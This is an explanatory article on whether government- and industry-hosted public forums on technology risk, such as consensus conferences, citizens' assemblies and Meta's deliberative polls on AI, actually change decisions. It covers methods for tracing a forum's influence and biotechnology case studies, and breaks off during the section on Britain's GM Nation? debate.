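# Do industry-hosted forums on technology risk change decisions?

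## What are these forums, and why do companies and governments hold them?

Since the late 1980s, governments and companies have invited citizens, critics and outside experts to forums where they discuss the risks of new technologies and advise the people who decide what to do next. Subjects have ranged from gene-modified crops and radioactive waste to harassment in virtual reality and the behaviour of AI chatbots. A forum may last from a few hours to twenty days and involve from a dozen to several thousand people. People have long disagreed about whether these forums change decisions or merely make them easier to defend, and the disagreement is sharpest when the company that makes the technology also pays for the discussion.

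Governments have held most of these forums. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, drew on 289 cases from between 1986 and October 2019 for its survey *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020). In each case, randomly selected citizens deliberated for a public authority. Technology companies have since taken up the idea. Malkin and Alnemr (2024) report in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, the theory that political decisions should result from fair and reasoned discussion among citizens.

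### How the main forms work

In a consensus conference, a small panel of lay people questions experts and writes a joint report. By convention the panel has 16 members, whom the organiser picks from volunteers to give a spread of backgrounds. *Open Channels* (Kass, 2001), a review for the UK Parliament's science office, describes two phases. The members first meet in private to discuss the subject and choose their questions. Then, over perhaps three days in public and with the press present, they hear and cross-examine expert witnesses and draft their report. In Denmark, whose Board of Technology made the format famous, the panel presents its recommendations to the government and the press, according to Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology*. Britain held its first national consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, in November 1994. Its panel included a road sweeper, an airline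 pilot, a retired engineer and an A-level student, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. The panel gives decision-makers a considered argument from non-specialists who have had time to learn the subject, though 16 people are not a statistical sample of a country.

Organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The organiser invites some 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draws roughly 30 to 200 members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, gender and social class. The members learn about the topic from experts and interested parties, discuss it in small groups and full sessions with a neutral facilitator, and settle on recommendations. Organisers often forward only the ones that more than 75% of members support.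 The recommendations go to a government or parliament, which is usually free to reject them. A large assembly has about 100 members and meets for about 20 days.

A citizens' jury is a small forum of perhaps 12 to 20 people that runs for three or four days. Kass put the typical cost in 2001 at £15,000 to £25,000, against about £100,000 for Britain's most recent consensus conference. The lower cost may help explain why British authorities, researchers and consultants had by then convened more than 200 juries but only two national consensus conferences.

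James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, introduced the deliberative poll in the 1990s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it. The organiser surveys a representative sample and gives its members a briefing with arguments on each side. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question a panel of competing experts, and answer the survey again. Moderators do not seek agreement. The host receives the percentages from both surveys and the difference between them, rather than a report. Many polls also survey a control group that does not deliberate, so that researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of news events.

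An in-person poll typically brings together 200 to 300 people over several days, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). Online polls can be much larger and shorter. Stanford's video platform replaces the human moderator with software that manages the speaking queue, limits monologues and prompts quiet participants. In December 2022 Meta used it for a forum on bullying and harassment in the "metaverse", its term for shared virtual-reality spaces, with a sample of 6,488 people from 32 countries. Gelauff and colleagues list five hours of scheduled small-group time per participant for that forum, and 3.8 hours for Meta's forum on AI chatbots the following year.

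For comparison, the OECD advises at least four full days in person for forums meant to produce informed recommendations. The comparison is a little unfair to deliberative polls, whose participants have less to do because they rate proposals someone else has written. However, whoever writes those proposals largely determines what participants can express.

In a stakeholder dialogue, the host invites people with something at stake, such as campaign groups, unions, local residents or business partners, to deliberate and negotiate over a particular issue. Participants are not chosen by lottery, and the dialogue has no standard length. The result goes straight to the host and may be an agreement, a shortlist of options acceptable to everyone, or just a clearer account of the disagreement. Participants tend to know more than a lay panel does, and a campaign group that dislikes the outcome can go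 back to campaigning, but they speak for organisations and not for the public at large.

A standing advisory body is a permanent group of outsiders whom a company appoints and consults repeatedly. Its members can learn more about the company than a weekend panel could, though they often depend on the company for their information. The best-known similar body is the Oversight Board, which Facebook (now Meta) set up to second-guess its most controversial decisions (Levy, 2022, *Inside Facebook's conscience*). The board is more than advisory, since its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

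The most minimal kind of forum is a user vote, in which a company puts a proposed rule to every account holder and counts the answers. The company doesn't select a sample or brief the voters, and the only discussion is in comments users post beforehand. Facebook adopted such a system in 2009 and promised to treat a result as binding if at least 30% of active users voted.

### Who pays, who runs the forum and who decides

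People arguing about whether a forum is independent often confuse three roles. The host pays for the forum and sets its question. The organiser recruits the participants, prepares the briefing and runs the sessions. The decision owner is the person or body with the power to do what the forum recommends. In a company forum the host and the decision owner are usually the same firm, but in a government forum they may well be different bodies. For example, a British research council paid for the 1994 conference on plant biotechnology and the Science Museum ran it, but neither had the power to regulate gene-modified crops.

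A forum can also have several funders. The government, a research council and UK Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste company, funded Britain's second consensus conference, which was held in 1999 on radioactive waste. The organiser, a research charity, kept all three funders off the steering group, and Kass treats this separation as part of what makes participants see a forum as fair.

A company can have a university run its forum, as Meta did in October 2023 for a forum on chatbots. Meta chose the four countries (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States). Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the design, working with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The polling firm YouGov recruited the samples, and an outside advisory committee vetted the briefing materials. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545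 people discussed 38 policy proposals over one weekend.

Meta describes these forums as something it invests in, and only Meta could act on the results. Harris (2022), announcing the programme in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*, called the participants' recommendations "non-binding" and promised that Meta would respond publicly and explain any action it took. Stanford's role is therefore relevant to whether the sample was sound and the discussion fair, but it gave the university no say over Meta's products.

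"Industry-hosted" covers a wide range of forums. At one end, a company picks its own panel and meets it in private. Further along, the company pays outsiders to design the process. Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute's *Recursive Public* describes a pilot by one of ten teams that OpenAI funded to test public input into AI. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that Anthropic partnered with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, and had 1,000 people draft principles for AI. At the far end is the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, for which Stanford brought together six companies, including Microsoft, Meta and PayPal, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Involving six companies prevents any one of them from controlling the question, but the drawback is that no single company is responsible for the decision.

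### Why hosts turned to forums

For much of the 1980s, scientific institutions assumed that people who objected to a technology did not understand it, and that better explanation would change their minds. Critics called this the deficit model. Two episodes in the 1990s discredited it in Europe. During the epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease", British ministers had repeatedly assured the public that beef was safe, but in March 1996 the government announced a probable link to a fatal brain disease in humans. Genetically modified food began to arrive in European shops at about the same time, when the public had little reason to trust official reassurance.

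In 2000 a House of Lords committee reported a "crisis of confidence" in science and called for dialogue with the public at every stage, from setting research priorities to managing risks. Kass summarises the research behind this shift towards dialogue. People's attitudes to a technology also depend on whether they see a need for it, what they think motivates its developers, and whether they trust the institutions in charge of the risk, and more information will not settle any of these questions.

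Loss of trust cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some of the forums predate it. The Danish Parliament created the Board of Technology in 1986 to inform legislators and encourage public debate about technology. Britain's first consensus conference took place sixteen months before the BSE announcement.

Some companies began consulting the public after a disaster or protest. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. American chemical makers responded in 1988 with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, under which many plants set up advisory panels of local residents. In 1995 Greenpeace occupied the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic, and drivers in Germany boycotted Shell's petrol stations. Shell then opened a dialogue with its critics about what to do with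 the buoy.

Social media companies came under similar pressure a generation later, especially after it emerged in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns. Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) acknowledges a further difficulty the companies face with AI, which is that developers feed "values" into their models and somebody has to choose them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratic processes are particularly valuable for AI decisions that affect society as a whole.

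Hosts say that forums lead to better decisions and earn public trust. Companies also say that forums help them produce technology that reflects the people who use it. Critics suspect that hosts use forums to legitimise decisions they have already made, and Kass reports warnings that such forums would be "bland exercises in public relations". A host can want both good advice and political cover, and the OECD itself lists "greater legitimacy to make hard choices" among the benefits for governments.

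### The cases

The record stretches from the Danish panels of the late 1980s to a recent forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses, which Stanford held in collaboration with Meta for 550 people in India and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. The main cases are these:

| Year | Technology | Host | Form | Decision at stake |
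|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s onwards | Gene technology and others | Danish Board of Technology | Consensus conferences | National law and policy |
| Late 1980s onwards | Chemicals | US chemical plants | Standing advisory panels | Safety and emissions at the plant |
| 1994 | Gene-modified plants | UK research council | Consensus conference | How to regulate the crops |
| 1996–97 | Offshore oil | Shell | Stakeholder dialogue | What to do with the Brent Spar |
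| 2005–08 | Nanotechnology | UK universities, campaigners and research funders | Citizens' jury, public workshops | Which research to fund, and how to govern it |
| 2009, 2012 | Social media | Facebook | User votes | Terms of use and privacy rules |
| 2020 onwards | Social media | Facebook (Meta) | Standing body with binding powers | Which posts to remove or restore |
| 2022 | Social media | Meta | Pilot forums in five countries | How to treat misleading climate content |
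| 2022 | Virtual reality | Meta | Deliberative poll | How to act against bullying and harassment |
| 2023, 2024 | AI chatbots and agents | Meta | Deliberative polls | How the products should treat users |
| 2023 | AI models | OpenAI | Grants to ten outside teams | How to take public input on AI behaviour |
| 2023 | AI models | Anthropic | Online drafting of principles | Which principles a model should follow |
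| 2025 | AI agents | Six companies, convened by Stanford | Deliberative poll | How to develop and deploy agents |
| 2025 | AI wearables | Meta, with Stanford | Deliberative polls | User controls and rules on data capture |

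## How can anyone tell whether a forum changed a decision?

A forum has influenced a decision if, without the forum, the decision owner would have chosen differently or acted at a different time. Suppose a company has already scheduled new parental controls for March when a forum in January asks for them. The controls appear in March as planned. The company can truthfully report that it did what the forum asked, but the forum had no influence. Nobody can observe what the decision owner would have done without the forum, so any claim of influence rests on an estimate.

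*Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) applies this counterfactual test to 488 recommendations from six citizens' assemblies on climate policy, held in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and the city of Berlin. Pfeffer and several co-authors used more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys to judge whether the authorities would have made the same decision on each recommendation, in the same form and at the same time, without the assembly. They found influence in 51 cases, about one in ten. Of these, 48 came from France, where the president had promised to pass on the assembly's proposals "without filter". The same method would work for any forum that produces a list of recommendations.

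### Kinds of influence

A forum's influence is most obvious when the decision owner drops a plan or adopts one it had rejected. A forum can also lead the decision owner to modify a plan, to delay it or bring it forward, or to take up a problem that was not on its agenda. A change in how decision-makers see an issue is harder to detect. Regulators assessing a new crop, for example, might start to consider who controls farming as well as whether the food is safe, years before this affects any rule.

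Reversals seem to be rare. Pfeffer found no case in which an assembly stopped a government plan or fundamentally changed a government's position. More often, recommendations added something substantial to measures already under way (29 times) or gave such measures momentum (29 times). Eight recommendations introduced ideas that policymakers had not debated, and seven helped break a political deadlock.

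A forum can make a difference by supporting an existing idea. The French assembly wanted to limit building on open land, which the ecology ministry had long favoured but could not persuade the rest of the government to accept. Experts told the researchers that the assembly's support enabled the ministry to prevail. The resulting law requires France to halve the rate at which it builds over land and bring the net rate to zero by 2050.

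A forum can also influence a decision and still get much less than it asked for. The French assembly asked for a ban on domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government set the limit at two and a half hours, which covered only a few routes.

Pfeffer counted only collective decisions, such as laws and cabinet decisions. An assembly that persuaded ministers to take a problem seriously would score zero if no decision followed, so the count leaves out most agenda-setting and most changes of mind.

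### Why agreement does not show influence

Most researchers have used an easier method, comparing a forum's recommendations with later policy documents and treating a match as a sign of influence. *Deliberation and Policy-Making* (Jacquet and Van der Does, 2020) reviews the literature on "minipublics", the academic term for forums of randomly selected citizens, and finds three definitions of their consequences. Some researchers look for agreement between recommendations and decisions, some for evidence that policymakers considered the recommendations at all, and others for lasting changes in how an institution makes policy. Agreement is by far the most common definition; according to Pfeffer, Jacquet and Van der Does found it used in 105 of 131 studies. *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics*, by the same scholars, covers research from 1984 to 2018 and concludes that most of it takes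 a narrow view of what forums might affect.

Counting matches between recommendations and policies can overstate a forum's influence, because a forum and a government can want the same thing for unrelated reasons. Of the 488 climate recommendations, 211 added little, in whole or in part, to what the authorities were already doing or planning. Such overlap is partly to be expected, because the host often tells participants what it is working on, and the experts who brief them may well have advised the host too. For example, when a panel of 40 Brussels residents met in 2017 to discuss the region's transport, the administration drafting the new transport plan presented its main ideas to them.

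Hosts also report on themselves. In December 2022 the Berlin government announced that it would adopt 42 of its climate assembly's 47 recommendations in full or in part. RIFS, a research institute that had advised the assembly, reported this in *Berlin Senate Adopts Most of the Recommendations of the Citizens' Assembly*. Pfeffer, who puts the government's figure at 43, found that only two of the 47 had made a difference. The government had mostly listed existing or planned measures under the recommendations they resembled, so its statement could mislead without being false.

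Vague recommendations are easier to count as adopted when little has changed. The Brussels panel asked the region to set objectives for the public transport company that would make public transport competitive with the car. The final plan included the goal of competitive public transport, but no concrete measure to achieve it. A researcher who sorts recommendations into "adopted" and "not adopted" will count that as a success. A company that receives a recommendation to "be transparent about AI" could satisfy it with almost anything, including a page it published the year before.

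A host can also adopt only the easy recommendations. An adoption rate counts a new help page the same as a change to the business model, so a company can reach a high rate without doing anything expensive. But selective adoption does not prove bad faith. The Brussels panel wanted a road toll that only non-residents would pay. Officials said European law would not allow this and pointed out that residents made up a large share of the traffic. The plan instead proposed a charge per kilometre for everyone.

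A company that tightens its rules after a forum may be responding to something else, such as a lawsuit, a new law, bad press or a competitor's announcement. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, add that a forum's effects may appear months or years after it ends, when outside events have had more time to influence decisions.

Finally, forums that fail tend to leave less of a record than forums that succeed. The OECD reported that in 76% of 55 forums the authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations. The political scientist Hendriks responded that such "astonishing success rates" should make readers ask what the OECD was counting. Which forums it counted also matters, because the 55 are less than a fifth of the 289 cases in its survey, and hosts who ignored their forum had little reason to track what became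 of its proposals.

Most of these errors exaggerate influence, though some hide it. Officials sometimes go back to an old report when an opportunity arises, after researchers have stopped looking for effects. A host may also drop an embarrassing plan before the forum meets because it expects awkward questions, and comparing recommendations with decisions would not reveal that.

### An invented example

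Suppose a company holds a forum on its chatbot and receives 20 recommendations. A year later it reports implementing 15 of them, an adoption rate of 75%. A researcher obtains the company's earlier policies and product plans and finds that 9 of the 15 were already policy when the forum met. Another 3 were already planned for the coming year, and the company introduced them on schedule. The company would not have made the remaining 3 changes without the forum. The forum therefore changed the outcome for 3 of its 20 recommendations, or 15%.

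The company's figure of 75% accurately measures how far its conduct now agrees with what participants wanted. That may be worth knowing, but it does not show whether the forum was worth holding.

The lower figure can also be misleading. If the forum had led the company to introduce one of the planned features a year early, that feature would count as influence on timing and the total would rise to 4. A percentage also doesn't show how large a difference the forum made, and one of the three real changes might matter more to users than the other 19 recommendations put together.

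### How researchers trace a decision

Pfeffer's method for a single recommendation has four steps. The researcher first checks whether the policy existed before the forum reported. If it did not, the researcher checks whether policy later moved in the direction the forum recommended. If it did, the researcher uses interviews and earlier plans to estimate what the decision owner would have done without the forum. The influence is the difference between that estimate and what happened.

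In the third step, which is the difficult one, the researcher asks how likely each piece of evidence would be if the forum had mattered and if it had not. A press release that credits the forum is likely either way, so it proves very little. Pfeffer classes an official response that presents a decision as in line with a recommendation as "extremely weak" evidence in most contexts. A clear statement from a credible insider can be enough to establish influence. So can several weaker signs together, for example when a decision repeats the forum's proposal almost word for word, nobody in politics had discussed the idea before, and it cost almost nothing to adopt. The researchers recorded the result as uncertain in 13% of cases because the evidence was too thin or contradictory.

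Another tool, the "sequential impact matrix", compares the decision-maker's position before the forum with the policy that came after it. The political scientists Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts developed it because the usual comparison of texts ignores the forum's political context. The researcher classifies each recommendation by whether it repeats the decision-maker's earlier agenda ("continuous"), adds to it ("enriching"), introduces something new ("innovating"), contradicts it ("shifting") or calls for the decision-maker to abandon a plan ("inhibiting"). The researcher then records whether the later policy contains each recommendation fully, partly or not at all. Under the counterfactual test, a "continuous" recommendation normally shows no influence.

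In *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation*, Vrydagh (2022) applied the matrix to the Brussels panel's 74 ideas. The first version of the transport plan matched 48 of them (65%) at least partly and 32 (43%) in full. The plan fully adopted 25 of the 44 ideas that fitted the politicians' existing agenda and 7 of the 30 that were new to it, so the panel appeared to have contributed seven new ideas.

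Vrydagh removed even those after interviewing seven people involved in the follow-up. The officials who wrote the plan could not remember learning anything new from the panel. Vrydagh had taken the "before" position from a party manifesto and a coalition agreement, which did not include everything the officials had in mind. This problem is likely to be worse with companies, which don't publish manifestos and usually don't publish their product plans. An outsider may see a feature appear after a forum and have no way to know that engineers started building it months earlier.

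However, the same interviews revealed influence that did not show up in the documents. Several political parties had been reluctant to take space away from cars. The minister's staff used the panel's report to persuade them that ordinary residents wanted change, and the plan then passed without fierce opposition. The panel may therefore have helped the plan pass while changing almost none of its text. Here, legitimating the plan was also a way of influencing the decision, because greater public acceptance made it easier for the government to act.

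Surveys can cover more decision-makers than interviews, and researchers can ask directly what respondents would have done without the forum, but the answers depend on memory and candour. An official may credit a forum out of politeness, or deny its influence to seem in charge. Vrydagh, who warns that some interviewees may have overstated the importance of particular institutions, tried to correct for this by speaking to people from several. Statistical comparisons of many forums don't rely on any one person's account, but they show average effects and cannot link a particular recommendation to a particular decision.

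### Judging the process

Evaluators often assess both how well the organiser ran a forum and what came of it. Rowe and colleagues did this for *GM Nation?*, the British public debate on gene-modified crops in 2003, using a checklist that Rowe and Lynn Frewer had drawn up three years earlier. Five of its nine criteria concern whether the public is likely to accept the forum as fair: participants should be representative, the organisers should be independent, the public should have a say early on, the process should be transparent, and the result should genuinely influence policy. The other four concern whether the process works: participants should have adequate resources and a clear task, and the forum should have a structured way of reaching conclusions and give value for money.

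Only one of the nine items on the checklist is about influence, so a forum can score well overall and change nothing. Rowe and colleagues mostly measured process, partly because outcomes take so long to appear, and they argue that a good process makes a good outcome more likely. Even if they are right, we can't safely infer influence from a good process. Scotland's climate assembly had what Pfeffer calls a sophisticated design, but none of its recommendations changed a decision.

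The evaluators of *GM Nation?* did not receive the organisers' list of objectives until after the first workshop. Rowe and colleagues compare judging a forum by criteria chosen afterwards to a football match in which the goalposts become visible only at the final whistle. A host that wants others to believe its claims can avoid this problem by publishing its current plans, and what it would count as success, before participants meet.

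### Is influence the right yardstick?

Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, argue that nobody should judge forums solely by their short-term effect on policy. Their main example is Denmark's consensus conferences, which they describe as part of a long national tradition in which ordinary people, rather than experts, have the best view of the common good. On this account, a conference helps to sustain a particular idea of what Denmark is and who may speak about its future, even if parliament ignores the report. Horst and Irwin acknowledge that it is "very hard to find examples" of conference recommendations that went directly into public policy.

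The argument is a good reason not to call a forum worthless because it changed no law. It is a weaker defence of a host that promised influence. The board in charge of *GM Nation?* itself listed an impact on government among its signs of success, so it was fair for evaluators to look for one. Rowe and colleagues also give an ethical reason to check, that participants should not be deceived about what their contribution will achieve. People who give up a weekend because a company says their views will shape its product have a claim on the company that people attending a public lecture do not. The company can avoid this obligation by promising less. Critics can fairly hold Meta to the public explanation it promised.

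The Danish case is also hard to transfer to companies. Horst and Irwin stress that the conferences grew out of a shared language, history and political culture, and they caution against assuming the format works the same way anywhere. A company's users in several countries share a product, which is a much weaker basis for a civic tradition.

### A scale of evidence

The following scale ranks claims about a forum's influence by how well anyone has checked them, from weakest to strongest. It does not measure the size of the change, so a forum at the bottom may have had a large influence that nobody outside the host can verify.

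| Grade | What supports the claim |
|---|---|
| Host says so | The host reports that it acted on a recommendation, and outsiders cannot check. |
| Matched | Outsiders can see a decision that fits the recommendation, but do not know what the host was already planning. |
| New | Evidence from before the forum indicates that the host had no such plan. Other pressures could still explain the change. |
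| Traced | Internal records or people involved connect the change to the forum and deal with the other likely causes, but the account comes from the host or organiser. |
| Traced and independently confirmed | Someone with no stake in the result has examined the connection, using more than the host's own account, and reached the same conclusion. |

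## Did government-run forums on biotechnology change law or policy?

Gene technology in food and medical testing has been the most popular subject for consensus conferences worldwide, as Hendriks reports in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (2005). Denmark, Germany, Britain and France all held publicly funded forums on it between 1987 and 2003, which can be compared with the forums that companies run. In Denmark, parliament made several decisions that matched what lay panels had asked for. In the other three countries, the forums mostly supported what officials already wanted or reported when no decision was pending.

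### Denmark

In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in farming and industry, and timed it to coincide with a parliamentary debate on the subject. The lay panel's report covered ethics as well as risk. Parliament accepted one of the report's key recommendations by excluding animals from the national gene technology research programme for 1987 to 1990, according to Levidow (2007), in *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*.

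Parliament might have done this without the panel, because its "green" majority was already cautious about gene technology. A year earlier that majority had passed the Gene Technology Act, which forbade the release of gene-modified organisms unless scientists knew enough about the ecological consequences. This amounted to a ban for several years. NOAH, the Danish branch of Friends of the Earth, had helped to start the public argument with a series of booklets, and parliament had reserved part of an information budget for NOAH and some trade unions. However, the Act had left open which research the state should fund, and the panel addressed that question.

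Goodin and Dryzek (2006), in *Deliberative Impacts*, credit the conferences of the late 1980s with two more changes. Parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, and prohibited the irradiation of all food except dry spices. They acknowledge that nobody can prove the conferences were decisive, since policy might have been the same without them. They also set out to collect successes to answer sceptics, so their list doesn't show how often Danish panels succeeded. Hendriks reports that some conferences triggered new laws or amendments while others had little or no direct effect. The evidence for all three decisions is therefore only that they matched what the panels recommended, along with a plausible account of how the panels could have influenced them.

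For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), the political scientist Simon Joss asked members of the Danish Parliament whether the conferences had changed law or policy. Joss surveyed members by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public was aware of the conferences. Joss concluded that lay participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their own assessment, and thought it was more likely to be effective where it had links to a strong and articulate civil society.

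A survey like this can show whether MPs knew about the panels' reports and thought they were useful, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the reports changed the outcome of any vote.

Joss's point about civil society fits what happened after the first conference. Between 1987 and 1990 the Board and the Danish Adult Education Association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology, and the organisers often invited environmental groups to speak. Levidow argues that the conference influenced parliament mainly through this wider debate. Parliament's environment committee scrutinised the regulators' judgements, often using questions from campaigners. Danish officials in turn pressed the EU to consider how genetically modified crops would change farmers' use of weedkillers.

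If Levidow is right, the conference helped change what regulators had to examine. This influence is harder to establish than influence on a single vote, because NOAH alone organised ten public conferences in the same period, on subjects from organic farming to biological warfare, and the trade unions ran their own programme.

#### What tied the Board to parliament

Danish MPs were under no obligation to consider a panel's recommendations, although Hendriks notes that people often assume they were. Goodin and Dryzek describe only a general expectation that parliament and the parties would respond explicitly. The Board's main advantage was its regular contact with parliament. Parliament had founded it, and parliament's research committee was its official point of contact, as Heierbacher explains. The Board could therefore find out what parliament was about to discuss and have a panel report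 in time. MPs and committees sometimes requested a conference themselves, which meant that someone in parliament was interested in the panel's report.

The Board picks the audience for each project according to who can make the change, as EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* describes. Sometimes that audience is scientists rather than politicians.

Despite these ties, parliament was not willing to act on every complaint a panel made. In 1999 a Danish panel on genetically modified food asked for measures to stop "monopolistic companies" from controlling the products. Levidow reports that politicians and regulators tended to turn such demands into stricter rules on physical risks, which were easier to fit into EU law than a challenge to corporate power.

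The Board also depended on the state for money. According to Heierbacher, it received about 13 million kroner (some $1.7 million) a year and spent a third on assessing technologies and another third on public education. The government dissolved it in 2011. By then it had organised more than 20 consensus conferences, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. A foundation with a similar name took over its work and still uses the format.

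### Germany, Britain and France

Hendriks saw little evidence that consensus conferences outside Denmark had a substantive effect on policy. Many lacked the backing of a body like the Danish Board, and some took place after the government had decided. Elites who attended sometimes came away with a higher opinion of lay people but rarely changed their minds about the technology. Dryzek and Tucker, in *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, compare conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States and likewise conclude that the potential of such forums differs greatly between political systems.

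Most of the following account of these three countries comes from Levidow, a critic of the forums who relied largely on other researchers' accounts. Levidow's descriptions of who paid for the forums, what the organisers allowed and what each government did next are more useful here than the broader verdict that the forums "biotechnologised" democracy.

#### Germany: a dialogue that environmental groups left

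In 1991 and 1992 the German government held a dialogue on crops modified to survive weedkiller. A ministry that was strongly promoting biotechnology funded it, and the Wissenschaftszentrum, a social science institute in Berlin, ran it. The 50 or so participants included supporters and opponents of the crops, regulators, and representatives of farmers and consumers, but no lay people.

The ministry asked what consequences the crops might have. The environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused. This mattered because the critics had to produce evidence of a relevant risk. Without it, the state would have no grounds to ban the crops, even if supporters could produce no evidence of a benefit. The groups therefore had little to gain from the discussion unless they could demonstrate harm, and scientists had done little research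 on the possible harms at the time.

The groups pulled out before the dialogue reached its conclusions. They said it took up too much of their time, especially commenting on long expert reports. One of their experts later said, "I had not imagined that you could destroy participation by throwing paper" at people. The groups also wanted to keep their credibility with their own members and put their resources back into protest.

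Wolfgang van den Daele, who coordinated the dialogue, thought this was unreasonable. He believed that a group that presents its position as scientific has to accept scientific judgement on questions of fact. He later said that the groups really objected to the direction in which society was developing, and talked about risk instead of saying so. This was probably true of some of them. But the organisers had excluded the comparison with other kinds of farming, where that objection most obviously belonged, so the groups could hardly have raised it openly and stayed within the remit.

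The remaining participants largely treated the risks as similar to those of conventional crops and weedkillers, which existing procedures could handle. They therefore saw no need for political action in many areas, and government policy did not begin to change until 2002. The dialogue seems to have had no influence on policy, except perhaps to reassure a ministry that already favoured the technology.

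#### Britain in 1994: no decision to influence

The research council that paid for Britain's first consensus conference was reluctant to hold it. The Science Museum's staff, who proposed the conference, won the council over by choosing crops, which they regarded as the "least contentious" area of biotechnology. Civil servants objected that ministers were not debating crops at the time. Choosing crops therefore made the conference acceptable to the council but left it without a decision to influence. The council promised only to hold the event, which it hoped would improve public understanding of biotechnology.

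The panel was cautiously favourable to biotechnology. It thought British regulation was among the strictest in the world but could be better, and it asked for compulsory labelling of gene-modified food. It opposed any extension of patent rights, contrary to government policy. In private, some members had worried about who controlled the technology and set research priorities, but the organisers told them to write a single report with no minority views, and most of these concerns were missing from the text.

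Both sides then claimed that the panel's report supported them. The organisers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support", while the Genetics Forum, a campaign group, published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel disagreed with the government. Both could honestly claim support because the report contained material for each side.

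Officials in the environment ministry found the conference panel's report helpful in resisting pressure from biotechnology companies and other ministries to relax the environment ministry's rules. The report's influence was modest at most, since the officials might have held out without it.

The EU made labelling compulsory later in the decade, after a public row about exporters mixing modified and conventional soya beans from America. The change should therefore not be counted as a success for the panel.

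#### France in 1998: a panel that agreed with the government

France had a decision to make about genetically modified maize by the time it held its conference. French regulators had led the effort to approve one variety for the whole EU, but in February 1997 the prime minister refused to let farmers grow it in France. In November the government announced a citizens' conference on the Danish model. The agriculture ministry called it "a new way of elaborating decisions" and a form of participatory democracy, but never explained how the panel's views would affect what ministers did.

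OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, organised the forum and appointed a steering committee that chose only scientists to brief the panel. Even so, the panel raised questions beyond safety. It worried that multinational companies could threaten farmers' independence, and that modified rapeseed would spread through its pollen and seed. It asked for publicly funded research, for labelling and a way to trace modified ingredients, and for a wider range of people to have a say in scientific advice. Some members wanted a moratorium until all this was in place.

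Later the same month, by Levidow's account, the government announced similar reforms, with tougher criteria for approving crops and a broader range of scientific advisers. Ministries seldom draft reforms in a few weeks, so much of the package was probably under way before the panel met. Levidow says the panel's advice "anticipated the general direction of government policy" but also helped strengthen measures that some people in government had resisted. If so, the panel may have influenced how easily the reforms passed more than what they contained.

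The panel visibly lost on one point. It proposed making a citizens' commission part of the scientific advisory committee. OPECST's president, who presented the panel's conclusions to the government along with his own, recommended keeping the citizens in a separate body, which preserved the idea that scientific advice was neutral. The organiser therefore changed the proposal before any minister had to refuse it.

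### GM Nation?

Gene-modified crops were controversial in Britain by the late 1990s, as they had not been in 1994. Protesters were attacking field trials, and the government could not decide whether to permit a weedkiller-tolerant maize that the EU had approved in 1998. Conservation agencies warned that the weedkillers farmers would use on such crops might harm wildlife, so the government paid for large trials on working farms to measure the effect. In 2001 its advisory commission on agricultural biotechnology also recommended a public debate to address questions that the trials could not resolve.

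The government agreed, and in 2003 it ran three exercises at once. A panel of scientists reviewed the evidence on risk, officials reviewed the economic costs and benefits, and the public took part in a debate called *GM Nation?*. A steering board independent of ministers managed the debate, with a budget of £500,000 and a couple of months in the summer to complete it.

It began with small workshops, mostly of people with no involvement in the issue. Their concerns shaped the questions for everyone else. Six large regional meetings followed, and then local meetings that anyone could organise or attend. Goodin and Dryzek count about 675 open meetings, and Levidow gives a total attendance of more than 20,000. People returned about 37,000 feedback forms, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*.

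The organisers knew that open meetings would attract people with strong views, so they also recruited ten "narrow but deep" groups, excluding anyone with much prior knowledge of the controversy or involvement in it. Each group met for a day, spent two weeks learning about the subject, and then met for another day. These groups were the part of the debate most like a citizens' jury, though they produced no joint recommendations.

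#### What the government promised

The government promised to take public opinion into account "as far as possible". *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) describes this as a pledge to consider lay views alongside those of expert advisers when deciding whether to allow commercial growing. *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) quotes the official objective of giving the government "meaningful information" about the range of public views to "inform decision making".

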